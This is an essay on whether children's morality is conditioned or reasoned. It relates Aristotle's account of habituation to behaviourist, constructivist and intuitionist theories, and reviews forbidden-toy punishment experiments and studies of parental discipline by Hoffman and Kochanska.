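# Is children's morality conditioned or reasoned? The developmental evidence and what it says about habituation

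## Two readings of Aristotle on habit, and four accounts of children's morality

Moral development is the process by which children form views about how people ought to treat one another and come to act on them. Psychologists have studied it for about a century and still disagree about how it works. Some think children take on norms because adults reward some acts and punish others. Others think children work norms out by considering how acts affect people. A third group thinks children judge by quick feelings that nobody taught them, and a fourth thinks they infer the rules of the people around them. Philosophers have an older version of this dispute. Aristotle wrote in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, around 350 BCE, that people become good by practice, and scholars still argue about whether this practice is closer to drill or to learning.

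Suppose a two-year-old girl hits her brother to get his toy truck. Her father takes the truck away, tells her sharply that hitting hurts, and points to her brother, who is crying. Much the same thing happens every few days for months. By the age of four she has stopped hitting him, even when the two of them are alone.

Any part of the episode could have changed her behaviour. Losing the truck may have taught her that hitting would not get her what she wanted. The sharp voice may have made her uneasy about raising her hand. The father's words gave her a reason not to hit, and the crying may have upset her even without them. Perhaps she noticed that nobody at nursery hits, or simply learned to talk well enough to ask for the truck. Her good behaviour at four is consistent with all of these explanations.

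### Conditioning, reasoning and internalization

Conditioning is learning in which behaviour or feeling changes because of what it has been paired with or what has followed it, without any grasp of why. In classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs, a neutral event comes to produce a response because it has regularly preceded something that already does. The father's voice frightens the girl, and because it keeps coming just after she raises her hand, raising her hand eventually makes her uneasy. In operant conditioning, which B. F. Skinner made famous, the consequences of an act change how often it occurs. Reinforcement makes the act more frequent and punishment makes it less so, so a girl who loses the truck each time she hits will hit less. Neither process requires her to understand that hitting hurts.

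Reasoning here means reaching or changing a judgement because of something the child takes to count for or against an act. It need not be spoken or even very explicit. A girl who stops herself from hitting her brother because she sees that it would hurt him is reasoning in this sense, even if she could not explain herself afterwards.

Internalization means coming to keep a norm as one's own, without outside pressure. Showing that a child has internalized a norm does not settle how she acquired it. A behaviourist can say that the girl internalized the norm when she began to feel uneasy even when her father was out of the room, and a theorist of moral reasoning can say that she internalized it when she saw the point of it.

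### What Aristotle claimed

At the start of Book II, Aristotle separates intellectual virtues, which grow mainly through teaching, from moral virtues such as courage, temperance and justice, which come from habit. The moral virtues cannot be in us by nature, he argues, because no training can change what a thing does by nature: throw a stone upwards ten thousand times and it will still fall. Nature only makes people capable of receiving virtue. They then acquire it as they acquire a craft, by exercising it. People become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre, and likewise "we become just by doing just acts". Playing the lyre also produces bad lyre players, and for that reason crafts need teachers. Habituation is the usual English name for this process. (Psychologists use the same word for the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus, which is a different thing altogether.)

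The claim looks circular, and Aristotle addresses this in chapter 4. People who do just acts would seem to be just already, as people who write grammatically would seem to know grammar already. He replies that this is not true even of grammar. A pupil can produce a correct sentence by chance or with prompting, and becomes a grammarian only when the sentence comes from the pupil's own knowledge. Virtue requires more than this. The merit of a craft product lies in the product itself, whatever the maker's state of mind, but a just act is done justly only if the agent knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchanging character. He says that knowledge matters little among these conditions, while choice and firmness of character count for everything and come from doing just acts often.

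So a girl who hands back the truck because her father is standing over her does a just act, but does not do it justly. This distinction removes the circle, but Aristotle says little about how repeating the outward act could produce someone who chooses it for its own sake. His interpreters disagree about how it does.

### The mechanical reading

On the mechanical reading, habituation consists of repetition and the conditioning of desire, and reason comes later. Several passages favour this reading. In Book II, Aristotle attributes moral virtue to habit rather than teaching, describes it as a matter of feeling pleasure and pain at the right things, and calls punishment a kind of cure that works by pain. He also places moral virtue in the part of the soul that does not itself reason, which has led many readers to conclude that training it involves no thought.

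Schionas (2014) goes furthest, arguing that habituation is a form of operant and social conditioning. Sanderse (2018), in *Does Aristotle believe that habituation is only for children?*, reports that Joel Kupperman associates habituation with Pavlovian conditioning and expects good habits to become less useful as a growing person meets unfamiliar circumstances. Harley's thesis, *The Goal of Habituation in Aristotle*, defends a more careful version, which it calls neo-mechanical. On this account, habituation is non-rational throughout, and its goal is a person moved by desire for honour and fear of shame. Such a person has a thin idea of the noble, roughly "what people honour", and later teaching explains why noble acts are noble.

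### The intelligent reading

On the intelligent reading, habituation trains perception, feeling and judgement together, so reasoning is involved from the start. Sherman (1989), in *The Fabric of Character*, is its best-known defender. "Acquiring virtue is not a mindless process," Sherman writes, citing a line in Book VII where Aristotle says that habituation itself teaches correct opinion about first principles. Sherman sees practice as repeated attempts at a goal, in which the learner considers what went wrong and adjusts the next attempt. In a later chapter, *Character Development and Aristotelian Virtue*, Sherman allows that beginners start from rules of thumb, such as that giving to the needy is generally generous, and treats emotions as ways of noticing what matters in a situation. Sorabji likewise holds that the learner has to work out what a situation calls for, and comes to like responding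 in that way.

Aristotle's text supports this reading fairly well. In chapter 2 of Book II, he says that no set of precepts covers particular cases, and that agents must judge what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do. If each just act differs from the last, then repeating just acts cannot mean repeating the same movements. Vigani, in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, adds that Aristotle thinks the non-rational part of the soul can listen to reason and be persuaded by it. Vigani also argues that if habituation were mindless, children would need only enforcers rather than teachers. The "paradox" of Vigani's title is the worry that drilled habits would undermine the reflection that virtue requires, and it arises only if habituation is drill.

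The intelligent reading does not claim that children already act from virtue. Hampson argues in *The learner's motivation and the structure of habituation in Aristotle* that learners can acquire virtuous motives without having them first, and in the chapter *Aristotle on the nature of ethos and ethismos* finds the label "non-rational" misleading. Sanderse is sympathetic to Sherman's account but thinks Sherman stretches the word "critical" by applying it to a learner who knows only that certain acts are just.

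Two important interpreters do not fit neatly into either reading. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, distinguishes "the that", knowing that an act is noble or just, from "the because", understanding why it is. Somebody tells the child that sharing is just. The child finds out that this is true, and makes the judgement her own, by sharing and coming to enjoy it. She understands why it is true later, with practical wisdom. Sherman, as Sanderse reports, objects that this puts a non-rational phase before a rational one and leaves the transition between them mysterious. The objection seems to apply more to the order of Burnyeat's phases than to his description of the early one, because a child who discovers by practice that sharing is worth doing has learned something about sharing, which is more than conditioning provides. A different weakness in his account is that children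 often dislike sharing, and practice will not reveal the pleasure of an act to someone who finds it painful.

The other awkward case is Howard Curzer, who draws a sharp line between habituation and teaching. On his view, telling a child not to bang on her drum while grandma is napping is teaching, not habituation (Curzer 2023). This can make habituation sound mechanical, but Vigani thinks Kristján Kristjánsson was wrong to read an earlier statement of Curzer's view that way. Curzer also says that habitual actions are chosen, and warns against modelling the virtues on mechanical habits like hammering. A child can exercise judgement while nobody is instructing her, so habituation can involve thinking even if it excludes teaching.

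### What the readings predict about children

Experiments on four-year-olds can show whether the process each reading describes would produce the results Aristotle wanted, though not which reading matches what he meant. Such experiments need predictions to test, and defenders of the readings mostly leave these unstated.

If the mechanical reading describes how children learn, a young child's conduct should follow her history of rewards and punishments. At first, explanations should add little beyond the effect of the tone of voice. She should apply her norms to new situations that resemble the old ones on the surface, and those norms should change slowly, through new consequences. On Harley's version, she should also care a good deal about who might praise or shame her. On the mechanical reading, children eventually learn to reason, so evidence of reasoning in ten-year-olds hardly counts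 against it.

If the intelligent reading is right, practice combined with a reason the child can grasp should work better than practice alone, and even a preschooler should distinguish cases that look alike but differ in their point. She need not be able to state the point. Burnyeat's learner may firmly know that sharing is just without being able to say why, so a child's failure to explain herself when questioned is weak evidence that she was merely conditioned.

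### Four accounts of how children acquire norms

Behaviourism, which John B. Watson founded in 1913 and Skinner developed, holds that norms come from outside the child. Adults reinforce some acts and punish others, which produces what people call conscience. Hans Eysenck described conscience as a set of conditioned anxiety responses. Albert Bandura's social learning theory later added that children also learn by imitating other people and seeing what happens to them.

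The cognitive-developmental account began with Jean Piaget's *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), and Lawrence Kohlberg extended it from the late 1950s. It is a form of constructivism, the view that children build moral concepts by thinking about their own social experience. In this account, children at first confuse what is right with what authorities demand, and only later understand rules in terms of fairness and cooperation. The account is therefore consistent with obedience from fear, at least in very young children.

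Elliot Turiel's social domain theory, which dates from the 1970s, is also constructivist, but Turiel rejects the idea that young children confuse morality with convention. He holds that from an early age they treat moral matters (hitting), conventional matters (what to call a teacher) and personal matters (which friend to play with) as different in kind. They can do so because their experiences of these matters differ. A child who is hit cries whether or not there is a rule against hitting, while calling the teacher by her first name is an offence only if a rule forbids it.

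Intuitionism is the view that moral judgements usually arise from quick, affective reactions, and that people find reasons for them afterwards. Jonathan Haidt gave the best-known statement of this view in 2001. Intuitionists hold that children acquire norms as their culture shapes intuitions that evolution has prepared them to have. Intuitionism is often combined with nativism, the view that some moral capacities are innate. Kiley Hamlin has defended nativism using research with infants.

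The four accounts only partly match the two readings of Aristotle. Behaviourism describes roughly the process that the mechanical reading needs. Social domain theory, which credits young children with more ability than the other accounts do, suits the intelligent reading. Piaget's sequence could fit a mechanical reading in which reason develops late. Intuitionism is the hardest to place, because the trained perception that Sherman and Sorabji describe may also be fast and emotional. Evidence that children judge quickly therefore counts against their view only if it also shows that these quick judgements ignore the relevant facts.

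### Four tests

To decide between explanations of the girl who stopped hitting, a psychologist has to look at what she does when circumstances change. Four questions are useful:

- The unobserved test: does she keep the norm when nobody is watching?
- The new-cases test: does she apply it to cases on which nobody has corrected her?
- The revision test: does she change it when the reason for it no longer holds?
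- The permission test: does she keep it when an authority says the act is allowed?

Parents tend to care most about whether a child behaves well when no one is watching. If the girl hits only when her father leaves the room, his presence was controlling her conduct. Good behavior in his absence proves much less. Vigani, drawing on the psychologist Wendy Wood, notes that an established habit can continue after its rewards have stopped. Conditioned avoidance can be even more persistent, because a child who never hits never finds out that the punishment has ended.

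The new-cases test has a similar weakness. Conditioned responses spread to things that resemble the original; Watson and Rosalie Rayner reported in 1920 that an infant they had taught to fear a white rat also shrank from a rabbit. A girl punished for hitting may therefore stop pushing too, without knowing what the two acts have in common. The test improves if the experimenter includes acts that don't resemble hitting but cause similar distress, such as secretly tearing up her brother's drawing. It should also include acts that resemble hitting but may hurt no one, such as a pillow fight. Without such cases, the unobserved and new-cases tests together cannot distinguish a well-conditioned child from one who understands why hitting is wrong.

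The revision test is harder for a purely conditioned child. Suppose the boy in Curzer's drum example has learned to keep his drum quiet while his grandmother naps, and he now sees her get up and go out for a walk. If he was quiet because noise would wake her, he can start drumming at once. If scoldings have merely made him uneasy about drumming, seeing her leave won't remove the unease, which will fade only after he has drummed for a while without being punished. This slowness is typical of what learning theorists call model-free learning, which stores the past value of an act and does not work out its present effects.

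In the permission test, a teacher tells the girl that hitting is fine today. If she refrains from hitting because adults punish it, the permission removes her reason and should make her readier to hit. If she refrains because hitting hurts, her reason still holds. She may still go along with the teacher out of fear or politeness, so it helps to ask what she thinks as well as watch what she does.

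A conditioned child could pass either of these tests alone, but passing both would be much harder. A strong enough aversion to hitting would persist even if a teacher permitted it, and a child who had learned that adults' announcements signal safety would start drumming as soon as someone told him he could. But an aversion that persists despite the teacher's permission should also persist after the child hears that grandma has gone out. If the child's response is flexible enough to change with that news, it should change with the teacher's permission too. Conditioning therefore poorly explains a child who changes her conduct when the reason for a rule lapses but not when only the authority's attitude changes.

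Even that child need not be reasoning. An intuitionist can reply that she feels distress at the thought of someone being hurt, that the feeling disappears when nobody would be hurt, and that a teacher's permission does not change it. For hitting, the two explanations predict nearly the same behaviour. They are easier to separate over norms that arouse little feeling, such as a quiet-time rule with a practical purpose. A child who revises her judgement of such a rule as soon as the purpose no longer applies must be relying on what she knows about that purpose.

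## Punishment, threats and explanations in forbidden-toy experiments

If conditioning explains why the girl stopped hitting her brother, it also has to explain why she doesn't hit him when her father is out of the house. Behaviourists of the 1950s and 1960s thought that punishment left children with an anxiety that persisted even when the punisher was away. To test such ideas, they forbade children to touch attractive toys, left them alone with the toys, and watched from behind a one-way mirror.

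### The anxiety theory of conscience

O. Hobart Mowrer gave the theory its standard form in 1960. In his account, classical conditioning first makes the girl afraid of the sensations of hitting, such as the feel of her arm going up. When she lowers her hand, the fear fades. Through operant conditioning, that relief reinforces lowering her hand, so she stops sooner next time. Her father doesn't need to be there, because her own movement triggers the fear.

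In *Punishment*, a 1963 address to the Eastern Psychological Association, Solomon used this two-process account to attack Skinner's claim that punishment suppresses behaviour only temporarily. Most of the evidence came from animals. Solomon's laboratory had swatted some puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. When the puppies later had only horsemeat, they starved rather than eat it. These observations were preliminary. Solomon thought the pellets mattered a good deal, because an animal that can get what it wants another way will give up the forbidden way after quite mild punishment.

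Schleifer (1971), in *Moral Judgments of Children*, points out that learning theorists considered restraint internalized, in both animals and children, if it persisted when nobody was watching. By that standard, the puppies had internalized a norm about horsemeat. Martin Hoffman, whom Schleifer cites, considered this a primitive kind of internalization, because an outside threat still drives the behaviour even if the person is unaware of it.

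Justin Aronfreed, who did much of the work with children, doubted that conscience was a single thing. DePalma (1972), in *The Effects of Social Class, Moral Orientation, and Severity of Punishment*, quotes his view that moral orientations result from "different patterns of social reinforcement". DePalma tested 128 eight-year-old boys in a game with toy soldiers, in which they lost Tootsie Rolls as punishment. For most of the boys, an experimenter first set the punishments at a high, medium or low level, and then the boys punished themselves. The experimenter's earlier punishments strongly influenced the boys' responses. Self-criticism and attempts to make amends also followed different patterns, as Aronfreed would have expected. But DePalma thought that the boys were partly imitating the experimenter, and copying an adult's standards does not require anxiety.

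### Punishing the reach or the act

The anxiety theory predicts that the timing of a punishment affects how well it works. If the father shouts as the girl's hand goes up, fear attaches to the start of the movement, when she can still stop. If he shouts after the blow, fear attaches most strongly to what she feels by then, so on later occasions it peaks too late to stop her. Solomon describes an effect of timing in cats. Cats that received a shock while eating became afraid to eat, and after a few repetitions some starved themselves. Cats that received the shock before the food, as a signal that food was available, ate within seconds.

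Aronfreed and Arthur Reber tested the prediction in 1965 with schoolboys of about nine or ten. On each trial, the experimenter set out an attractive toy and a dull one and asked the boy to pick one up and talk about it. If he chose the attractive toy, the experimenter said "no" sharply and explained that it was for older boys. Some boys were told this while they were still reaching, and others only after they had held the toy for a moment. Both groups soon learned to choose the dull toy. The experimenter then left each boy alone with a new pair of toys. The boys who had heard "no" while reaching touched the attractive toy much less often than those who had heard it after picking the toy up.

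Richard Walters, Ross Parke and Valerie Cane found much the same thing in the same year, with boys in their first years of school. They also showed some of the boys a film in which another child played with forbidden toys and was then either rewarded or punished. The boys then spent 15 minutes alone with the toys. Those the experimenter had stopped early were better at resisting the toys, and boys who had seen the child in the film punished touched them less than boys who had seen him rewarded.

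Punishment's effect grows with its intensity, as the theory predicts. Solomon reports that weak shocks merely arouse an animal, stronger ones temporarily suppress the act, and the strongest make the animal give it up completely. Experimenters working with children used unpleasant noises instead of shocks. According to Schleifer, Parke and Walters (1967) found in *Some factors influencing the efficacy of punishment training for inducing response inhibition* that intense punishment works better, as long as children can tell which acts bring it on.

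These results fit the behaviourist account of conscience well and are the best evidence behaviourists had for it. They also fit a simpler explanation. Early punishment may work better because it makes the rule clearer, whether or not it also makes reaching for the toy more frightening. A boy who hears "no" as he reaches learns that he mustn't touch the toy, while a boy who has held it for two seconds before anyone objects may reasonably wonder whether he held it too long.

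Two other findings favour the information story. Moffitt (1982), in *Relevance to Delinquency/Deterrence of the Learning Theory Model of Punishment*, notes that animals need several punishments before they give up any act other than eating, and that people probably need fewer because they can understand the rule. People also learn to suppress an act more easily when they are aware that it leads to punishment. Children can also learn restraint without being punished themselves. In *The effect of observation of model behavior on the establishment and stability*, an experiment with 90 preschool and primary-school boys, those who watched televised boys resist forbidden toys broke the rule less than boys who saw no model, both immediately and a week later. They had not been scolded for reaching or seen anyone else scolded, so it's hard to see how they would have acquired a conditioned fear of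 reaching.

Recent work treats this communicative side of punishment as central. MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025) describes a computational model in which observers simultaneously infer how unacceptable the act was and how legitimate the authority is. When a penalty looks too harsh, people may decide that the authority cares about something other than justice. In Mowrer's theory, by contrast, a harsher punishment simply produces more fear.

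### Adding a reason

In a 1969 experiment with boys of about six to eight, Parke studied reasons and punishment together. He varied when an unpleasant buzzer sounded, how loud it was, how friendly the experimenter had been beforehand, and what the boys heard about the toys. Some heard little more than that they should not touch certain ones, while others heard that the toys might break or wear out and that the experimenter had no others like them.

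When the boys were given no reason, Parke found the familiar pattern that early punishment worked better than late, and loud better than soft. When they were given a reason, they resisted better overall, the buzzer's timing no longer mattered much, and its loudness mattered less. These results fit poorly with a pure conditioning account. If the buzzer attaches fear to the beginning of the reach, it should do so whether or not the boy also knows that the toy is fragile. The results also fit poorly with the mechanical reading of Aristotle, on which explanations should add little for young children beyond the tone of voice.

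I wouldn't be in the spirit of Parke's design to conclude that reasons can replace punishment, though, because every boy heard the buzzer.

The reason also took longer to say than the bare prohibition, so it may have worked partly by drawing attention to the rule. *Effects of rules and directed delays on components of children's inhibitory self-control* (1978) reported an experiment in which children who heard a general, positive reason for holding back did better than children who heard an arbitrary rule or no rule. Children who had practiced waiting for rewards over gradually lengthening delays also held out longer before first touching the toys. The effects were stable over a week.

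How well a reason works depends on its kind and on the child's age. In work that Parke reviewed in 1974, three-year-olds responded well when told that a toy was fragile and might break, but much less when told that it belonged to another child. Five-year-olds responded to both reasons. J. Allan Cheyne similarly found that an appeal to ownership added more to a prohibition for eight-year-olds than for kindergarten children. This is roughly what one would expect if children had to understand a reason for it to work, since three-year-olds know what a broken toy is, while ownership is a more abstract idea. A behaviourist could reply that older children have been scolded more often about other people's property, so the words "it belongs to someone else" have become a warning signal. But this explanation has to assume a different history of punishment for each reason that works.

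### Mild and severe threats

Parke measured whether children touched the toys. In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, Aronson and Carlsmith (1963) tested whether children would stop wanting a toy they had obediently left alone. Their subjects were 22 children at the Harvard Preschool, aged about four. The experimenter had played with them for several weeks beforehand. Each child ranked five toys by choosing between every pair. The experimenter then forbade the child to play with their second favourite and left the room for ten minutes.

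In the mild condition, the experimenter said he would be annoyed if the child played with the forbidden toy. In the severe condition, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. Every child went through both conditions, on average 45 days apart, and half received the mild threat first. None played with the forbidden toy under either threat, though one or two touched it. Afterwards the children ranked the toys again.

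| Condition | Liked the toy more | No change | Liked it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Toy taken away, no threat | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 45 days after mild threat | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 45 days after severe threat | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The immediate difference between the two threats was highly significant (p < .003). The third row suggests that the severe threat did not make the toy more desirable. Several weeks later, Aronson and Carlsmith repeated the procedure with half the children, but this time the experimenter simply took the toy with him. Afterwards, 64 per cent of the children liked the toy more, the same share as after the severe threat, perhaps because they had grown bored with the other four toys. The severe threat seems to have added nothing to the toy's appeal, which tended to rise anyway, whereas the mild threat lowered it.

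Under the ranking method, a second-ranked toy can rise only one place but can fall three. Careless re-ranking would therefore produce more falls than rises, which may account for some of the eight children who liked the toy less. It can't explain the difference between the conditions, because it would affect both equally.

It is less clear whether the change lasted. The last two rows compare 11 children who received the mild threat first with 11 who received the severe threat first, and the difference is not significant. Schleifer cites the experiment as evidence that children resist temptation better after a mild rebuke, but it cannot show this because all the children resisted.

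Jonathan Freedman studied later behaviour in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). He told boys of about seven to ten that it was wrong to play with an expensive robot. Some heard only this mild threat, while others were also told that he would be angry if they played with it. Several weeks later, a woman who did not mention the earlier threat gave the boys a test in the same room and let them play with the toys while she marked it. Roughly a third of the boys who had received the mild threat played with the robot, compared with a clear majority of those who had received the severe one. The mild threat was no more effective than the severe one when Freedman had stayed in the room during the original temptation, so the boys apparently had to resist by themselves for the difference to appear.

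Freedman gave the second opportunity only to boys who had resisted the first time. This could have biased the comparison if the most tempted boys had given in under the mild threat and been excluded, but very few boys in either condition gave in the first time.

In 1973, Mark Lepper tested whether the effect of resisting a forbidden toy carried over to a different temptation. Three weeks after second-graders had resisted a toy under a mild or severe threat, a different experimenter gave them a game in which they could win prizes by falsifying their scores. Children who had resisted under the mild threat cheated less than those who had done so under the severe threat. Also in 1973, Mark Zanna, Lepper and Robert Abelson reported that a mild threat lowered a toy's appeal more when something reminded the children of the prohibition while they were alone.

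### Dissonance or self-perception

Aronson and Carlsmith explained their result by cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that people find it unpleasant to hold two beliefs that clash and will change one to reduce the discomfort. A child who wants the toy but isn't playing with it needs a justification. The severe threat is enough, but the mild threat isn't, so the mildly threatened child also decides that the toy isn't so good after all.

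Daryl Bem's self-perception theory leaves out the discomfort. Bem thought that people often infer their own attitudes from what they do, much as they would infer someone else's. A child who has left a toy alone for ten minutes, with little to fear, concludes that she can't have wanted it much. (The overjustification effect, in which rewards reduce interest in an activity, may depend on a similar inference.)

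Dissonance theory and self-perception theory both explain the change in toy rankings. Lepper's result is harder to explain by a change of mind about the toy, because liking a toy less gives a child no reason to be honest about a score. Self-perception theory explains it more naturally, since the children may have concluded that they were the sort of children who do as they should. A dissonance theorist can reply that the children justified their restraint by deciding that breaking rules is wrong. The experiments do not clearly separate these accounts, but other evidence has weakened the case for dissonance. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported that 39 laboratories, with nearly 4,900 participants, had failed to reproduce a classic dissonance effect in which adults shift their attitudes more after freely choosing to write an essay against their own views. This failure does not refute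 the findings with children, but it is a reason to repeat those experiments with larger samples.

Neither account describes a child who understands the reason for a rule. In Aronson and Carlsmith's experiment, the experimenter never told the children why they shouldn't play with the toy. The children were explaining their restraint to themselves. This involves more thought than conditioning, but a child who decides that a toy is boring has not learned that playing with it would be wrong.

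### What the children had learned

Conditioning explains the results of the unobserved test reasonably well. Boys whom an adult had punished early mostly left the toys alone, at least for the few minutes the test lasted. Toner, in *Punitive and non-punitive discipline and subsequent rule-following in young children*, is less optimistic about longer periods. Rats that have received shocks for pressing a lever often press it more than before once the shocks stop, and Toner suggests that punished children may likewise learn when punishment is likely and behave accordingly. Freedman's severely threatened boys fit this description, since they left the robot alone while the threat applied and played with it once the threat no longer applied.

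The evidence on new cases is thinner. Aronfreed and Reber's boys avoided a toy they had not seen before, but it was another attractive toy on the same table, and conditioned responses spread to similar things. The topic of whether punishing one act suppresses a wider class of acts got little attention. Moffitt found no studies of it, though Cheyne (1971) had studied generalization in boys a decade earlier in *Some parameters of punishment affecting resistance to deviation and generalization of a prohibition*. Lepper's honesty result is the most interesting exception, because cheating at a game does not resemble touching a toy.

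Freedman's second session resembles a permission test, since a new adult let the boys play with whatever they liked. Most boys from the mild condition still avoided the robot. They may have kept to a norm despite the adult's permission, or they may just have lost interest in the robot. Freedman had told them that playing with it was wrong but not why, so it isn't clear whether a thoughtful boy should have kept avoiding it.

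All of these results have limits. The samples were often small, many of the experiments included only boys, and the children faced trivial rules from adults who were not their parents. Aronfreed himself warned, in a passage that Moffitt quotes, that choosing between a "correct" toy and a forbidden one is a poor test of whether punishment can suppress something that a child is strongly motivated to do. A child who is furious with a sibling, for example, has a stronger motive to break a rule than one who would quite like to pick up a toy.

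It's also doubtful that leaving a toy alone is moral behaviour. Researchers now use a version of the task to measure self-control in infants. In *Associations between touchscreen exposure and hot and cool inhibitory control*, an experimenter showed ten-month-olds a glittering wand, told them not to touch it, put it within reach and turned away for 30 seconds. The score was how long the infant waited, which isn't evidence that the infant has a norm against touching the wand. With older children too, an unexplained rule against touching a toy is closer to what Turiel calls a convention, because touching it harms nobody.

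With Parke's reasons, however, playing with the toy could wrong someone else. A fragile toy that another person needs may break, and taking a toy that belongs to another child wrongs that child. A revision test would be most informative here, but the forbidden-toy experiments did not include one. An experimenter could tell a boy that the toy is fragile, sound the buzzer when he reaches for it, and later replace it with an identical-looking toy that he has seen survive a fall. If he had been protecting the first toy, he could pick up the new one at once, but he should still hesitate if the buzzer had made him afraid to reach.

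## Discipline at home

Unlike the experimenters with their toys, the father of the girl who hits her brother lives with her and has corrected her dozens of times. Researchers can't randomly assign fathers to shout or explain for several years, so psychologists who study discipline at home mostly observe or question families and look for patterns. This lets them study real conflicts, but makes it much harder to tell what caused what.

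### Hoffman's theory

Martin Hoffman, whose theory has guided most of this research, thought that discipline works by directing a child's attention. In 1967, he and Herbert Saltzstein distinguished three kinds of discipline. Power assertion relies on force, threats or the removal of privileges. Love withdrawal makes a child feel that affection depends on behaving well. In induction, a parent points out how an act affects others or explains why it is wrong. Parents mix the three freely, as the girl's father does when he asserts power by taking the truck and uses induction by pointing to her crying brother.

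Losing the truck makes the girl think about the truck and her father, and whether she is frightened or furious, she learns mostly about him. When her father points to her brother, she looks at her brother instead. Hoffman held that even toddlers feel some distress when someone else is distressed, and when her father tells her that she caused it, her sympathy turns into guilt. After enough of these episodes, the thought of hitting reminds her of the crying, and she feels some of the guilt before she strikes. Hoffman also thought that children remember what they were told better than who told them, so the girl eventually thinks of "hitting hurts" as her own idea.

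Under the theory, parents sometimes need to apply pressure. A child holding a new truck may ignore a quiet explanation, so her father has to be firm enough to get her attention, but not so harsh that fear or anger keeps her from taking in what he says.

A behaviourist can accept much of this. If crying upsets the girl without any training, then a blow followed by crying is an ordinary conditioning trial, and Aronfreed explained sympathy in roughly that way. But this account leaves out the father's explanation. In 1979, Carolyn Zahn-Waxler, Marian Radke-Yarrow and Robert King trained mothers to record how their toddlers reacted when someone was upset. Toddlers made amends more often if their mothers explained to them, with obvious feeling, what they had done to the victim. Neither calm explanations nor sharp prohibitions without a reason were associated with more amends. This is a problem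 for the mechanical reading of Aristotle, because neither the feeling nor the explanation seemed to be enough alone.

### Hoffman and Saltzstein's evidence

Hoffman and Saltzstein studied more than 400 seventh-graders in the Detroit area. The children finished stories about a child who had done wrong, and the researchers scored the endings for guilt. The children also gave their views on moral problems and described their parents' discipline. Teachers and mothers reported how the children behaved when caught misbehaving, and classmates named the considerate ones. The researchers also interviewed some of the parents.

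In middle-class families, the mothers of children who scored well tended to use more induction and less power assertion. Love withdrawal and fathers' discipline had few links with the scores, and in working-class families hardly any pattern appeared. Hoffman and Saltzstein compared high and low scorers on each measure and reported which differences were statistically significant, but not how large they were.

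Some early attempts to build on Hoffman's work failed. In a 1970 thesis, Lifshin compared the parents of "humanistic" children, who judge acts by their effects on people, with the parents of "conventional" children, who judge by the rules. Of 33 variables that should have differed between the two groups, only fathers' expressions of disappointment did, and one or two would be expected to differ by chance.

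Later reviews give better estimates of how strong these associations are. Elizabeth Gershoff pooled 88 studies of corporal punishment in 2002. Children obeyed immediately much more often after it (an average difference of 1.13 standard deviations, from only five studies that varied a good deal), but those who received more of it scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on moral internalization. Hoffman would have expected both results. *Parenting and prosocial behaviors* (Wong, Konishi and Kong, 2021) combined 124 studies and found a correlation of .174 between authoritative parenting and helpful behaviour. Authoritative parenting combines warmth with firm rules and explanations, so it includes more than induction, yet it accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in children's helpful behaviour. *Maternal and Paternal Parenting and Child Prosocial Behavior* (2022) pooled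 29 studies and also found small associations, which were similar for mothers and fathers.

Yavuz, Dys and Malti (2022), in *Parental discipline, child inhibitory control and prosocial behaviors*, tested Hoffman's mechanism more directly. They questioned the caregivers of 301 Canadian children aged four, six and eight. Caregivers who reported using more induction described their children as more sympathetic, and the more sympathetic children helped and shared more. This is the chain Hoffman proposed, but the same person described the discipline, the sympathy and the helping, all at one time. Parents who like to think of their families as kind could have produced the whole pattern by rating all three generously.

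### Willing and grudging compliance

Grazyna Kochanska avoided this problem by watching the children. She thought obedience comes in two forms: committed compliance, in which a child eagerly takes up what the parent wants, and situational compliance, in which the child cooperates only while the parent keeps up the pressure.

*The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (Kochanska, Coy and Murray, 2001) followed 108 children in Iowa, observing them with their mothers at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. Each mother asked her child to clear up a lot of scattered toys and forbade the child to touch some very attractive toys on a low shelf. Observers coded the child's behaviour in 30-second segments.

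| | Clearing up | Leaving the shelf alone |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | Moves from pile to pile unprompted, may beam or clap | Looks but does not reach, says "no touch", turns away |
| Situational | Half-hearted, or stops unless the mother steps in | Stops when told, then drifts back and touches again |

Children showed committed compliance with the ban in 40 per cent of segments at 14 months and 85 per cent at 45 months. Clearing up was much harder, and even at 45 months they showed committed compliance in only 29 per cent of the clearing-up segments.

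The mothers then left the room, and the researchers watched whether the children kept clearing up or stayed away from the shelf. Of the 24 correlations between overall committed compliance and conduct when alone, 12 were significant and all but one were positive. The largest, .43, was between committed compliance at 45 months and clearing up alone at the same age. Situational compliance had no significant positive correlation with conduct when alone, and two negative ones of −.24. Committed compliance still predicted what the children did alone when Kochanska and colleagues controlled for how forcefully the mothers used their power.

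Conditioning explains half of these results well. Children who were more fearful of strange masks and odd objects at 22 months complied more willingly with the ban at 22, 33 and 45 months (correlations of .38, .39 and .25). Mowrer's theory predicts this, since a child who frightens easily should learn more readily to hold back. But fearfulness was almost unrelated to clearing up willingly at those ages (.11, .02 and −.07). The children who willingly left the shelf alone also didn't tend to be the ones who willingly cleared up, which is consistent with Aronfreed's doubt that conscience is one thing.

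The procedure doesn't show that a willing child has understood the rule. The mothers didn't need to say why the shelf was out of bounds, and if they had lifted the ban, a willing child would have had no reason to stay away. She has adopted her mother's aim, which takes her further than fear of punishment does, but she may have no view of her own about whether the aim is good.

Self-perception may partly explain why children who obey willingly go on to behave well when alone. In Kochanska's *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization*, 74 of the children described themselves at 56 months. Those who had complied willingly with bans saw themselves as more moral, and this self-view predicted how they behaved, but only among the boys. Lepper's honesty result might have the same explanation.

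### Fearful and fearless children

Kochanska's best-known claim is that fearful and fearless children need different treatment. Mild discipline worries a fearful child just enough to make her attend to the message, but a fearless child hardly notices it. If the fearless child's parents raise the pressure until she reacts, she will probably be too angry by then to take anything in. Kochanska therefore expected fearless children to acquire a conscience mainly through affection for their parents, which motivates them to cooperate without depending on anxiety.

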